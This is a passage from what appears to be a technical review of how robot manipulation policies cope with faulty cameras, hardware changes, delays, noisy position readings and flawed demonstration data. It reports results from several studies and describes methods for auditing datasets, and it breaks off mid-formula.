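Suh and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, and any fault was present from the start. With proprioception, the policy succeeded in all ten normal trials, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen one, and none with a black or frozen wrist camera. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with a faulty camera.

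Ten trials are enough to show that the policy fails with a faulty wrist camera. The difference between black and frozen images from the scene camera is less certain, since the 95% intervals for the success rate are 60% to 98% with black images and 24% to 76% with frozen ones. In two of the nine successful trials with black scene images, the robot touched something it should not have.

Freezing drove the arm closer to its joint limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the physical arm. This may be because the WidowX controller cut off large command steps and stopped each joint just short of its limit. The result suggests that an ordinary motion limit can prevent some of the extreme movements in the table, though it can't make the policy succeed.

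### Why a second camera is a poor spare

A scene camera may not make up for a failed wrist camera, even if it still shows the whole table. Suh and colleagues tested this by removing only the objects from one camera's picture, leaving them in place in the simulated world. With the objects missing from the wrist view, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7% of runs and GR00T in none, with or without proprioception. With the objects missing from the scene view and proprioception available, π0.5 succeeded in 42.0% of runs and GR00T in 82.7%.

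Proprioception made up for missing views of the robot much better than for missing views of the objects. When the arm links and gripper palm disappeared from the scene view, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of runs with proprioception and 18.7% without. This makes sense because joint readings give the hand's position but not the can's.

Training a policy with some images missing helps it use the remaining inputs. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the scene camera blacked out in 20% of the examples. Success rose from 22.0% to 94.0% when the scene camera was black, and from 2.7% to 53.0% when it was frozen. The policy still needed separate training to handle wrist camera failures. Blacking out the wrist camera in 20% of the examples raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% when that camera was black, and from 0% to 30.0% when it was frozen.

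Training with sensor faults sometimes increased unwanted contact, even when it also raised success. For the version without proprioception, training with a black wrist camera raised success under that fault from 0% to 56.0%, but contact with other objects rose from 0.4% to 3.5% of steps, compared with 2.3% in normal operation. When the wrist camera froze instead, the same training increased contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps, and the policy never succeeded.

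The other remedy requires no retraining. When software detects a black or repeated image, it replaces the network's features for that image with the average features from normal images. This raised π0.5's success with a frozen scene camera from 6.0% to 68.0% and reduced contact. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot also disturbed another object in 13.3% of runs, up from 6.7%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image tends to suppress movement, whereas the policy may treat the average features as a valid view and act on them.

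When the wrist camera failed around the time of the grasp, the replacement lowered success from 76.7% to 50.7% under blackout and from 68.7% to 47.3% under freezing. Keeping the arm moving is therefore not always the best response to a detected failure. The detector could instead trigger a stop that holds the gripper closed until someone checks the camera.

### Eleven changes to the hardware

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested faults that leave the cameras running but change the robot's setup. It kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and changed one of eleven hardware properties at a time, at five levels of severity. Nine models completed 881,500 simulated runs in total, 500 per model in each condition.

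Across the eight models that ran all four suites, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the lowest severity, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The table defines the middle level for each property.

| Property changed | Middle severity | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera position | 20° around the workspace, distance changed by a factor of 1.2 | 44.8% |
| Scene camera direction | Turned by 10° | 59.6% |
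| Robot base | Moved 5 cm and turned 10° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | Movements rotated by 10° | 75.2% |
| Scene camera lens | Field of view changed by 8° | 77.7% |
| Control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table height | Raised or lowered by 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads | 15% larger or smaller | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera mount | Turned by 4° and moved 10 mm | 89.0% |
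| Movement size | 20% too large or too small | 90.8% |
| Reported hand position | Random errors of about 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

These figures can't show which faults cause the most trouble in practice. Cui and colleagues chose the severity levels and do not claim that these match drift measured on real robots. Nobody has shown that a 10° calibration error is as common as a 4 cm change in table height. The 50.9% average comes only from the highest level, where the changes include a scene camera turned by 25° and a robot base moved by 15 cm, so it isn't a forecast for a typical workplace.

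Each run also contains only one fault, although a single collision could shift the camera, loosen its mount and upset the calibration. Fei and colleagues found that combined changes in lighting and image quality reduced performance more than expected from their separate effects. Hardware faults may combine in the same way, but these runs don't test that.

### When the camera moves

Moving a camera changes where objects appear in the image. If the camera moves closer, the same gap between the robot's hand and a can covers more pixels. A policy that learned distances from one fixed viewpoint may then command too large a movement.

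*HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on the 1,599 changed camera settings in LIBERO-Plus. The policies' first planned movements were off by only 1° to 4° in direction but by 17% to 28% in size, or about 2 to 3 cm on a 10 cm movement. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 62.5% of all the settings but in only 22.0% of those with the largest shifts.

Cui and colleagues checked whether objects had left the picture. In 5% of their runs with a changed camera, an object needed for the task was essentially never visible to that camera. Missing objects don't explain the largest losses, though. At the second-highest severity of camera-position change, OpenVLA-OFT fell to about 23% on one suite even though every necessary object stayed in view.

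The wrist camera, which stays in place when the scene camera moves, hides part of the problem. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) masked it during both training and testing in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. A fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 91.1% of runs with the scene camera in its usual place, but in only 16.8% across the LIBERO-Plus camera changes. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a π0.5 model with its wrist camera succeeded 76.5% of the time under the same camera changes. The two models were trained differently, so the wrist camera may not account for the whole gap.

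Huang and colleagues trained the policy on pairs of images that showed the same moment from two viewpoints, with the same correct action. This raised success under camera changes to 79.8%. Adding a penalty for different predictions from the two views raised it to 87.2%. When the penalty instead compared views of different moments, success fell to 25.8%, so the benefit depended on matching pairs. On three real-robot tasks with a camera position not used in training, the method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%.

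Lyu and colleagues left the policy unchanged and corrected the image instead. Their software works in four steps:

1. It compares the new view with one image from the original camera and estimates how the camera has moved.
2. It estimates the distance to each point in the new image and works out where the original camera would have shown that point.
3. It fills the gaps with parts of the original image.
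4. It draws the moving parts of the arm from the measured joint angles.

Without the last step, the correction lowered success rates. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.7% of runs with the uncorrected images and 72.8% with corrected images in which the arm looked torn and scattered. Drawing the arm from the joint readings raised success to 91.4%. Across all 1,599 settings, π0.5's success rate rose from 76.5% to 95.1%. The method needs a calibration of the original camera, and a fault in the joint readings would put the arm in the wrong place in the picture.

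### Correct images, wrong movements

Training on varied images doesn't protect against faults that leave the image unchanged. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had fine-tuned on altered scenes. The extra training raised average success across all five severities from 59.0% to 78.7% when the scene camera changed position, and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it turned. With a calibration error, success was 67.3% without the extra training and 66.3% with it. The two versions also differed by at most two points on every other property except the camera lens.

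The extra training pairs many different pictures of a situation with the same correct action, so the policy learns to ignore changes in the picture. With a calibration error, the first picture is exactly the same as before, but the arm needs a different command to reach the can. The altered scenes give the policy no practice at finding that command.

The form of the policy's output made a large difference. Most of the models output increments, such as "move 2 cm forward", but X-VLA outputs an absolute pose, the position and orientation that the hand should reach. Averaged over the five severities of calibration error, X-VLA scored 96.8%, close to its nominal 97.6%. The other seven models tested on all suites scored between 46.0% and 78.1%.

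Suppose the can is 20 cm away and the calibration error rotates every movement by 10°. A policy that outputs eight increments of 2.5 cm moves the hand 20 cm in the wrong direction, and it ends up

2 × 20 × sin(5°) ≈ 3.5 cm

from the can. Only then does it receive a new image and a chance to correct the error, and by that time the fingers may have knocked the can over.

With an absolute target, the controller recalculates the remaining gap at every control step. If it tried to cover the whole gap each time, the first movement would again end 3.5 cm from the target. The second, also rotated by 10°, would end 6 mm away, and the third about 1 mm away. A real controller covers only part of the gap per step, but the error shrinks in the same way, and the controller doesn't need a new image.

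This advantage depends on how the fault enters the system. Cui and colleagues rotated the movement towards the target but left the target correct. If bad calibration instead rotated the target around the robot's base, a target 50 cm from the base would shift by 8.7 cm, and the controller would move accurately to the wrong place. X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and chunk length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of absolute poses. Nor did X-VLA have a general advantage, as it scored only 29.5% when the scene camera changed position.

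Demonstrations can already contain a robot's errors in carrying out commands. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists communication delay, play in the gears, friction and contact among the reasons a robot's movement differs from its command. When the hand stops short, the person steering the robot commands it to move further. The recorded commands then include a correction for that robot, and this correction may be wrong after a repair or on another arm. The paper's method gives the policy the difference between commanded and actual motion as an extra input.

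### The wrong control rate

Changing how often the robot accepts a command also changes how far it moves on each one. In LIBERO, a new command normally replaces the old one after 50 ms, when the arm has completed about 17% of the requested movement, so the policy learns to request much larger movements than the task requires. At 5 commands a second instead of 20, the arm has 200 ms and completes about 64%.

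Cui and colleagues replayed one chunk of eight actions at both rates. The hand travelled 4.8 cm at the normal rate and 17.4 cm at the slow one. This is a single example from one task, but it fits the average results, in which success across the eight models fell to 15.3% at 5 commands a second.

The slow rate also makes the robot act longer without a new image. The eight actions OpenVLA-OFT predicts from each image normally take 0.4 seconds, but at 5 commands a second they take 1.6. To separate the causes, Cui and colleagues ran further tests at the slow rate. Under the standard rules, OpenVLA-OFT kept 10% of its normal success rate. Allowing four times as long to finish the task raised this to 21%, and making a new prediction every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80%. Most of the loss therefore came from acting too long on one image.

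A faster control rate can also reduce success. At 100 commands a second, π0.5 kept 93% of its normal success when it made a new prediction after every five actions, but 49% when it executed all ten predicted actions first. A chunk length that works at one control rate may therefore be wrong for another.

### Late images and mismatched clocks

If the hand moves toward the can at 0.2 m/s and the image is 100 ms old, the hand is 20 mm closer to the can than the image shows. When the image shows 50 mm left to the can, only 30 mm remain. A policy that commands the full 50 mm will overshoot by 20 mm unless a later image corrects the motion.

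Delay comes from the camera, from the time the policy needs to compute its action, and from the time the arm needs to respond. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which describes a system for recording demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, reports hardware delays from a few to hundreds of milliseconds. Camera images, hand poses and gripper readings can arrive with different delays, so the system measures the delays and aligns the data streams when the robot runs.

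Action chunks make the robot act on older observations. According to *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), if the policy needs d control steps to produce a chunk and the robot executes e actions from it, each action relies on an observation between d and d + e steps old. At 20 steps a second, with d = 2 and e = 8, that is 100 to 500 ms, during which a hand moving steadily at 0.2 m/s covers 20 to 100 mm. The policy planned some of that movement, so the distance isn't all error, but the policy can't react to anything that happens between the observation and the action.

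A steady delay does less harm if the demonstrations contain the same delay. Suppose the recording software stamps each image when it arrives, 100 ms after the camera took it. An image of the hand 20 mm from the can is then paired with the operator's command to close the gripper at the can. If images also arrive 100 ms late in use, the policy gives the command at the right place. If someone installs a faster camera, the policy closes the gripper almost 20 mm too early. If the recordings were correctly aligned and the images arrive late only in use, the policy closes the gripper too late.

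Simulated tests in *Reflex* (2026) of a humanoid robot that catches objects support the idea that delays in training and deployment should match. When given exact object positions, a controller trained with varying delays succeeded in 91.9% of catches at a delay of 60 ms but in 82.7% without delay. A controller trained without delay did best without delay. With images as input, even the controller trained with varying delays fell from 88.4% with no added delay to 72.7% at 60 ms and 32.3% at 120 ms. The figures come from one training run per controller, and catching leaves much less time for correction than picking up a can.

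Delay can also hurt tasks with still objects. In a pilot test, Cui and colleagues delayed each command by 400 ms, and OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of their benchmark because, in these tasks, software around the policy can remove its effect by letting the arm settle before requesting a new plan. When Lyu and colleagues made simulated robots hold still for 0.25 seconds at every new prediction, success changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. Waiting works in these tasks because the object stays in place, whereas an object on a conveyor belt would move away during the pause.

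*RAPAC-DP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the policy to plan from the moment its output will arrive. For a delay of four steps, for example, the policy receives the observation at step 100 of an ordinary demonstration and the actions from steps 100 to 103, which the robot will carry out during the delay. It must then predict the actions from step 104 onwards. This requires no new demonstrations, but the software needs the length of the delay and the list of queued actions.

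In 450 trials with a physical Franka arm, on tasks with still objects and a conveyor belt, this method succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at the high delay setting. Real-time chunking, which makes a new chunk continue the actions already under way, succeeded in 28.9%. The advantage was smaller in simulation, where this method averaged 63.3% and real-time chunking averaged 53.3% on three robomimic tasks at a delay of seven steps.

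*DexRoam* (2026), which trains a two-armed mobile robot partly on recordings of people, provides related evidence on timing errors in training data. People and robots perform the same task at different speeds, so a chunk of fixed length covers different amounts of progress. Without the step that aligns the two speeds, average success fell from 68.3% to 44.2%. This is a difference in pace, whereas a clock error shifts every image by the same amount relative to its action. None of these studies introduced such a shift into the recordings, so they don't show how much a 100 ms error in the recordings would reduce success.

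## Noisy position readings and how far the policy trusts them

Even a camera that works normally gives only an approximate object position. Vision software might place a can 8 mm too far left in one image and 5 mm too far right in the next. Developers often prepare a policy for these errors by adding random errors to the object positions in the training data while leaving the recorded actions unchanged. The policy then learns to respond less to the position reading and more to its other inputs.

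One of these inputs is the robot's own pose. People steer the hand toward the object, so partway through a demonstration the hand's position already shows roughly where the object is. Malili calls this second source of information a proprioceptive anchor and measures how trained policies combine it with the noisy reading.

### How much weight the reading gets

Consider a single direction, and let W be the can's true position. The policy has two clues to it:

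- The reading, Y = W + ε, whose random error ε has mean zero and variance s².
- The anchor m, the best estimate of W from the robot's pose, whose error has variance V.

Suppose the policy's implied estimate lies a fraction α of the way from the anchor to the reading:

Ŵ = m + α(Y − m)

The error of this estimate is (1 − α)(m − W) + αε. If the two errors are independent, its variance is

(1 − α)²V + α²s²

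This is smallest where (1 − α)V = αs², which gives

α = V / (V + s²)

Squared-error training produces this weight without the software explicitly calculating it, because if the demonstrator's command depends roughly linearly on the can's position, the best estimate of the position also gives the best prediction of the command. To measure α, Malili shifted the reading by 5 mm in each direction at moments early in the demonstrations and recorded how much the commanded movement changed. α is this change divided by the corresponding change for a policy trained on exact readings.

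For diffusion policies on robomimic's square-nut task, √V is about 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of noise, α is 6.5² / (6.5² + 12²) ≈ 0.23, so a reading that is 10 mm off shifts the estimate by about 2.3 mm.

| Training noise s | α from the formula | α measured | Classical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 12 mm | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 24 mm | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Malili estimated V from the policies trained at 12 mm, so the formula has to match at that level, and only the other two rows test it.

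The last column comes from errors-in-variables regression, the standard theory of fitting models to inputs measured with error. It uses the same formula but takes V from a statistical model of the demonstrations. A linear model can locate the nut from the hand's pose and gripper opening only to within about 30 mm, so the predicted α at 12 mm of noise is 900 / (900 + 144) = 0.86. Malili recorded this prediction before training the noisy policies, and the trained policies did not match it.

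The classical prediction fails because the networks act as if the pose located the object much more precisely than the prediction assumes. The implied error is about 7 mm for diffusion policies and 15 mm for a simpler regression network. For diffusion on the nut task, the anchor's actual error was close to the implied error at the training positions and about 1.3 times the implied error at new ones, so these policies rely on the pose slightly too much. With 12 mm of noise, the regression network's α fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when it was trained on 50 demonstrations instead of 200. With few demonstrations, a network can learn a tighter link between pose and object than exists outside them.

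Malili used V from the 12 mm policies to predict α for ten other combinations of task, policy type and noise level before training those policies. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the classical method. The largest error was 0.09, for the diffusion policy on the nut task at 6 mm.

The measurements rule out another explanation for a low α, that the policy has no anchor and treats the readings as noisier than they are. Such a policy would pull every estimate toward the average object position, even when the reading was exact. For an object 10 mm from the average, the estimate would fall short by 3.7 to 7.5 mm, depending on the policy. The measured shortfall was at most about 0.5 mm.

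### Why the protection disappears in use

The α of 0.23 describes the policy's response on recordings, where a person who could see the object steered the hand. When the robot acts alone, its pose results from the policy's own earlier decisions, so it may be less protected against a faulty sensor than this α suggests.

Suppose the sensor always reports the can 10 mm too far right, and the anchor starts at the can's true position. The first estimate is 2.3 mm too far right, and the hand moves toward it. The hand's new pose then suggests that the can is further right than it is. If we assume for simplicity that each new anchor is the previous estimate, the error grows to 4.1 mm after two decisions, 7.3 mm after five and 9.3 mm after ten.

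A more general argument doesn't need that simplification. Compare two situations:

- The can is in its usual place, but every reading is 10 mm too far right.
- The can really stands 10 mm further right, and every reading is exact.

If the robot starts from the same pose, the policy receives the same inputs whether the can has moved or a constant sensor offset makes it appear to have moved. Apart from any randomness in the policy, the robot therefore makes the same movements until the gripper touches something. A policy that reliably reaches a can that has moved must also follow a constant sensor offset. If it follows only half the offset, it will also go only halfway from the can's old position to its new one when the can moves.

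Malili tested this by adding a constant 10 mm offset to the readings and measuring how far the hand shifted at the moment the gripper first received a close command. Of 24 noise-trained policies, 15 performed the task well enough and had a low enough α for the test to be informative. In all 15, the hand followed the offset by more than α, so none kept the protection measured on recordings.

Malili had also made a stricter prediction, that every policy would follow the offset fully. To count as following fully, a policy had to shift the hand by a fraction of the offset that was at least 80% and above the midpoint between α and 1. Eight policies did so and seven fell in between, so the result is mixed. For one of the seven, the uncertainty interval reaches down to α, so that policy may have kept its protection.

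Three of the seven policies in the middle group were regression networks, and their partial response brought no benefit. When Malili moved the real object by 10 mm instead, they followed it only 60% to 81% of the way. Malili chose this analysis after seeing the first results. It was not repeated for diffusion policies, so the four in the middle group may still have some protection.

### Random errors, constant offsets and success

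Averaging reduces random errors if they are independent from one reading to the next. If a single reading has a typical error of s, the average of n readings has a typical error of s/√n. A policy that takes a reading every 0.4 seconds gets five in two seconds, and averaging them reduces 12 mm of noise to 5.4 mm. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset, such as one of 10 mm, no matter how many readings the policy takes.

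The policy can benefit from averaging over readings without calculating an average, because each action chunk moves the hand only part of the way and later readings can correct errors from earlier ones. In Malili's tests, even policies trained on exact readings responded to readings from two to five decisions back. Training on noisy readings did not clearly increase this averaging.

Giving the policy a history of observations also helps. Averaging four independent readings halves the noise from 12 to 6 mm, which should raise α from 0.23 to 0.54. In diffusion policies on the nut task, α averaged over all directions rose from 0.19 with one observation to 0.49 with four. When each error persisted for about 0.2 seconds, α rose only from 0.27 to 0.41, because neighbouring readings shared much of their error.

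Training on noisy positions made diffusion policies much less successful. On the can task, with perfect readings in use, their success rate was 100% after training on exact positions, 88% after training with 6 mm of noise, 65% with 12 mm and 22% with 24 mm. Even with 12 mm of noise in use, the noise-trained policies scored 12 to 72 points lower on this task than those trained on exact positions. Regression networks gained 17 to 30 points on the nut task from training on noise, so the right amount of training noise depends on the type of policy.

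Since success fell along with α, Malili tested whether α could predict the success of new policies. Before any rollout, Malili used measured α to predict that diffusion policies trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise would succeed in 76.0% and 40.2% of can-task rollouts. They succeeded in 75.8% and 37.5% of 120 rollouts each. A curve based only on the amount of training noise gives 74.7% and 39.7%, so α predicts success here but may not cause it. For regression networks, α was only weakly related to success.

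Malili's paper is a single-author preprint that covers two simulated tasks, with two training runs per setting. Malili tested only synthetic Gaussian noise, added to numerical object positions. Errors from real vision software depend on the viewpoint and on what hides the object, and a few can be very large. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for policies that work directly from images. The argument about constant offsets is more general, but it still requires that no other input reveals the error. A wrist camera, for example, would let a policy detect the error by showing the can beside the gripper instead of between the fingers.

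### When the robot's own pose helps or harms

In Malili's experiments, the robot's pose was accurate and the object's position was wrong. Studies that vary proprioception itself get seemingly contradictory results because they differ in where the error enters and which other inputs remain. Cui and colleagues found that random errors in the reported hand position did no harm, while Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *PredVLA*, measured large losses from corrupted proprioception. Suh and colleagues found that proprioception helps when a camera goes black. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that proprioception stops policies from coping with a new table height.

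In Cui and colleagues' main test, only the policy received noisy pose readings, and its cameras still worked. Two of the models tested, Nora and MolmoAct, don't take the reported pose as input. OpenVLA-OFT does but makes little use of it, since errors of around 50 mm and 8° changed its first action by only about 7% of a typical action's size. X-VLA, which needs the current pose to compute its absolute targets, lost 19.9 points at the same noise level.

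The low-level controller still used the true joint positions, so the arm carried out its commands correctly. When Cui and colleagues added 20 mm of noise to the controller's position estimate, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47% of runs, compared with 96% when only the policy received the noise. A faulty joint sensor would normally affect both the policy and the controller, so the 96% success rate doesn't show that a robot can tolerate such a fault.

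PredVLA, a small policy, constantly predicts its camera features and joint readings and uses the prediction errors to correct its internal state. Observations influence its actions only through these errors. Sawada and Kasahara replaced a quarter of the recent proprioceptive readings with readings from an unrelated run. Success fell by 5.7 points on LIBERO's Spatial suite, 4.4 on Goal and 49.7 on Object. Replacing half the visual observations lowered success by less than five points on each suite.

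These replacements are much larger errors than the noise Cui and colleagues added, and they also affect the gripper reading, which Cui and colleagues left clean. On the Object suite, switching off the proprioceptive correction lowered success by only 14.2 points, so PredVLA did better with no proprioceptive correction than with a partly wrong one. Frozen camera images likewise did more harm than black ones in most of Suh and colleagues' tests. With all correction switched off, PredVLA still succeeded in 78.1% of Object runs, so it can perform much of the suite without any sensory feedback. The small effect of visual corruption is therefore not evidence that its vision is robust.

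When a camera is blacked out, the pose reading is still correct and replaces some of the missing information. In Suh and colleagues' Spatial runs, removing proprioception lowered π0.5's success rate from 23.3% to 12.7% with the scene camera blacked out, and from 21.3% to 0% with the wrist camera blacked out. When an image was frozen, proprioception raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

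In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the pose reading and the images were correct, but the relation between pose and object had changed. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, all recorded with the table at 80 cm. They then ran 30 trials at each of three table heights. The results table gives the number of successes at each height.

| Pose information given to the policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
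|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pose | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured pose, shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Measured pose, trained with height errors of up to 5 cm | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| None | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the demonstrations, a given hand height always corresponded to the same height above the table. The policy could use this as a shortcut, which was then wrong by 8 or 10 cm when the table moved. The policy succeeded again when the researchers shifted the reported pose to match, so the reading caused the failure. Training with errors in the reported height, the reverse of Malili's procedure, makes the pose less reliable, so the policy learns to depend more on the cameras.

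Removing the pose works only if the policy outputs movements relative to the hand's current position, as Zhao and colleagues' policy does. The same view can then require the same movement at any table height. The cameras must also show everything the task requires, as the difference between 17 and 29 successes at 90 cm suggests. A policy without proprioception has less other information to use when a camera fails. Recording demonstrations at several table heights should weaken the shortcut while keeping the pose available, but Zhao and colleagues kept the height fixed to test the policy itself.

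Another option is to change how the policy learns from vision and proprioception. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) reports that training with both can suppress the use of vision, which causes failures when the robot changes from one kind of movement to another. Its remedy keeps proprioception as an input but adjusts the training updates to the part of the network that processes it. The adjustment is made only early in training, for example in the first 50 passes through the data, and its size depends on the phase of the movement.

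## Checking the demonstrations before training

Conflicting strategies, long pauses and accidental pairings of task and scene all leave traces in the recordings, so a team can look for them before it trains a policy. An audit should first check that the recordings are correct, because any quality score computed from the recordings means little if the software stored the actions wrongly or mistimed the images. It should then examine how the recordings combine conditions such as task and scene, and only then rank individual demonstrations.

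### Replaying the actions

The first step is to replay the stored actions from a few demonstrations per session on the robot, with the objects in their original places, and compare the hand's new path with the recorded one. If the new path is rotated or too short, the actions may be in the wrong coordinate frame or units, or the robot may be running at the wrong control rate. Replay can also show that the recordings lack information about force, as it did when Li and colleagues replayed hand-guided demonstrations of pressing a pump.

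A good demonstration can fail on replay. Replay is open loop, so if the can stands a centimetre from its original place, the gripper may miss it even with perfect recordings. Comparing the paths in free space avoids this problem. Reasoning supports replay as a routine check for a whole dataset, but its effect on later failures is untested.

Replay in simulation is slower to set up but lets people study how the operators worked. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a task in which 40 passers-by had used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour its topping onto ice cream. Each person had up to three minutes of practice and one attempt. Two experts labelled the replays, and a third checked the labels. Of the 40 people, 33 succeeded, but about 48% of the recorded time was taken up by pauses, mistakes, exploratory movements and realignments.

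A script found the pauses, which the researchers defined as one second without control input. The other labels needed human judgement. For example, people often moved the hand back and forth near a jar. The researchers counted this as alignment if it brought the hand closer to the target, even though it looks like poor control. A rule that deleted all such movements would remove some examples of careful positioning.

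### Checking the timing

To find a delay between commands and movement, software can shift the recorded command speeds against the measured hand speeds until the two curves match as closely as possible. If the best match is at a shift of two steps in a recording at 20 steps a second, the arm lags its commands by about 100 ms. To check the camera's timing, the operator can open and close the gripper several times at the start of each session, and the team can compare when the fingers move in the images with when the gripper reading changes. At 30 frames a second, a single opening or closing gives the offset only to within about 33 ms, so using several gives a better estimate.

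A delay is most worrying if it changes between sessions or differs from the delay on the robot that will run the policy. These timing checks are also based on reasoning.

### Counting combinations

The next step is to count the recordings for each combination of task, operator, viewpoint, lighting, object position and date, taking two factors at a time. The date matters because a camera may move between sessions. Six factors make 15 pairs, so software should produce the tables. Object positions need grouping first, for example into nine zones of the tabletop.

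Suppose a team has 200 demonstrations of putting a can in a bin. Operator A grips the can from above, and operator B grips it from the side.

| Operator | Daylight | Evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The empty cell means that every evening demonstration uses a side grip. If a policy trained on all 200 demonstrations fails more often in the evening, those failures alone can't show whether the cause is the darker images, B's grip or the smaller number of evening recordings.

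The team can still separate some effects. They can train one policy on B's 60 daylight recordings and another on B's 60 evening recordings, then test each in the light it was trained on. The operator and the amount of data are the same, so light is the main difference. To compare the operators, the team can train one policy on 60 of A's daylight recordings and another on B's 60. However, the dataset can't show how well a policy would learn A's grip from evening recordings, because A has none. If B had worked only in the evening, neither comparison would be possible, because operator and light would always change together.

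More evening recordings from B would not fill the empty cell. If A records 80 demonstrations in the evening, both lighting conditions will have the same mix of operators, and the normalised mutual information between operator and light will fall from 0.30 to 0. If A has time to record only 20, they will make up a quarter of the evening demonstrations, and the light will still be linked to the grip but no longer determine it.

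Tables of pairs can miss a link between three factors. Take four equally large groups of recordings:

- can, left camera, daylight
- can, right camera, evening
- cup, left camera, evening
- cup, right camera, daylight

All three tables of pairs have every cell filled, but the viewpoint and the light together identify the task exactly. The team should therefore also count combinations of three factors if the dataset is large enough. It should list any factor with only one value, such as the table height in Zhao and colleagues' pen task, as a condition to vary in later tests.

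A table also can't include a factor that nobody logged. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the data, but each occurred more often with a different background colour. Against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, and only 44% of its attempts succeeded. A table of motion by background colour would have shown the imbalance if someone had logged the background. Experiments like this support the reasoning behind factor tables, but they don't measure how many failures the tables would prevent.

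### Scoring demonstrations from the recordings alone

Once the dataset as a whole looks sound, the team can rank individual demonstrations. The simplest scores need only the hand's recorded positions. Path length is the total distance between successive positions, and a high value suggests detours, although reaching a can at the far edge of the table takes a longer path however well the operator works. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a high average suggests shaky steering. Both scores take seconds to compute, but *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) found that neither tracked human quality ratings consistently across tasks.

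DemInf, which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced, uses the observations and the actions but needs no test runs or quality labels. It rewards demonstrations that add to the mutual information between observation and action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

The first term is high when the actions vary across the dataset. The second is low when the observation makes the action predictable. DemInf estimates each recorded step's contribution in four stages:

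1. Two networks compress every observation and every action chunk into a few numbers.
2. For each recorded step, the software finds the distance to the k-th nearest other step. Two steps count as close only if both their observations and their actions are close.
3. It counts how many other observations lie within that distance, nₛ, and how many other actions, nₐ.
4. The step's score is −ψ(nₛ + 1) − ψ(nₐ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm.

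Suppose k is 5. In a consistent operator's recording, the five matches are near, so the search takes in only 6 observations and 40 actions, for a score of about −5.6. If an operator acts differently in similar situations, the search has to go further to find five matches. It might take in 60 observations and 200 actions, for a score of about −9.4. The software averages the scores over each demonstration, and the team removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

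Hejna and colleagues report that filtering demonstrations with DemInf improved policies by 5–10% on robomimic. They also note that DemInf can favour demonstrations with long pauses, because a robot that stands still is highly predictable, and that it assumes every demonstration completes the task. A team using DemInf therefore has to remove pauses and failures first. Even good operators' scores drop during a grasp, because the moment when the fingers close is hard to predict, so deleting low-scoring steps instead of whole demonstrations could remove the grasp itself.

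### A ten-second score and what it measures

Sojib and colleagues' metric, published in May 2026, is much cheaper. It took about 10 seconds per dataset, compared with 300 minutes for DemInf and 360 for CUPID. Its only input is the position of the hand over time. A Fourier transform splits this signal into slow and fast components X(k), and the score W is their total power, summed over the three directions:

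W = Σₖ |X(k)|²

The team discards the demonstrations with the highest W. Sojib and colleagues reason that jitter and abrupt corrections add power at high frequencies. However, the formula adds up all the frequencies, and Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, then gives

Σₖ |X(k)|² = T Σₜ |x(t)|²

where T is the number of steps and x(t) is the hand's position. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions. If someone shuffled them at random, the path would become extremely jerky, but W would stay the same.

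As written, W equals T² times the hand's mean squared distance from the origin of the coordinate system. A demonstration of 300 steps therefore scores 2.25 times as high as one of 200 steps through the same region. Scaling the power differently could weaken the effect of duration but would not make the total sensitive to jitter. The metric may work mainly because weaker operators take longer, which a team can check by comparing its ranking with one based on duration alone. The metric could also penalise good demonstrations in which the object stood far from the origin. Subtracting the average position and summing only the high-frequency power should measure jitter more directly, though this variant is untested.

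### Scoring by the effect on a trained policy

The other two methods first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, then use the results to choose the data for a second policy. CUPID needs the trained policy, its demonstrations and a set of rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on a physical robot.

CUPID estimates how each recorded step affected each action in the rollouts. If the policy took action a′ in situation s′, the influence of a recorded step (s, a) is

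−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

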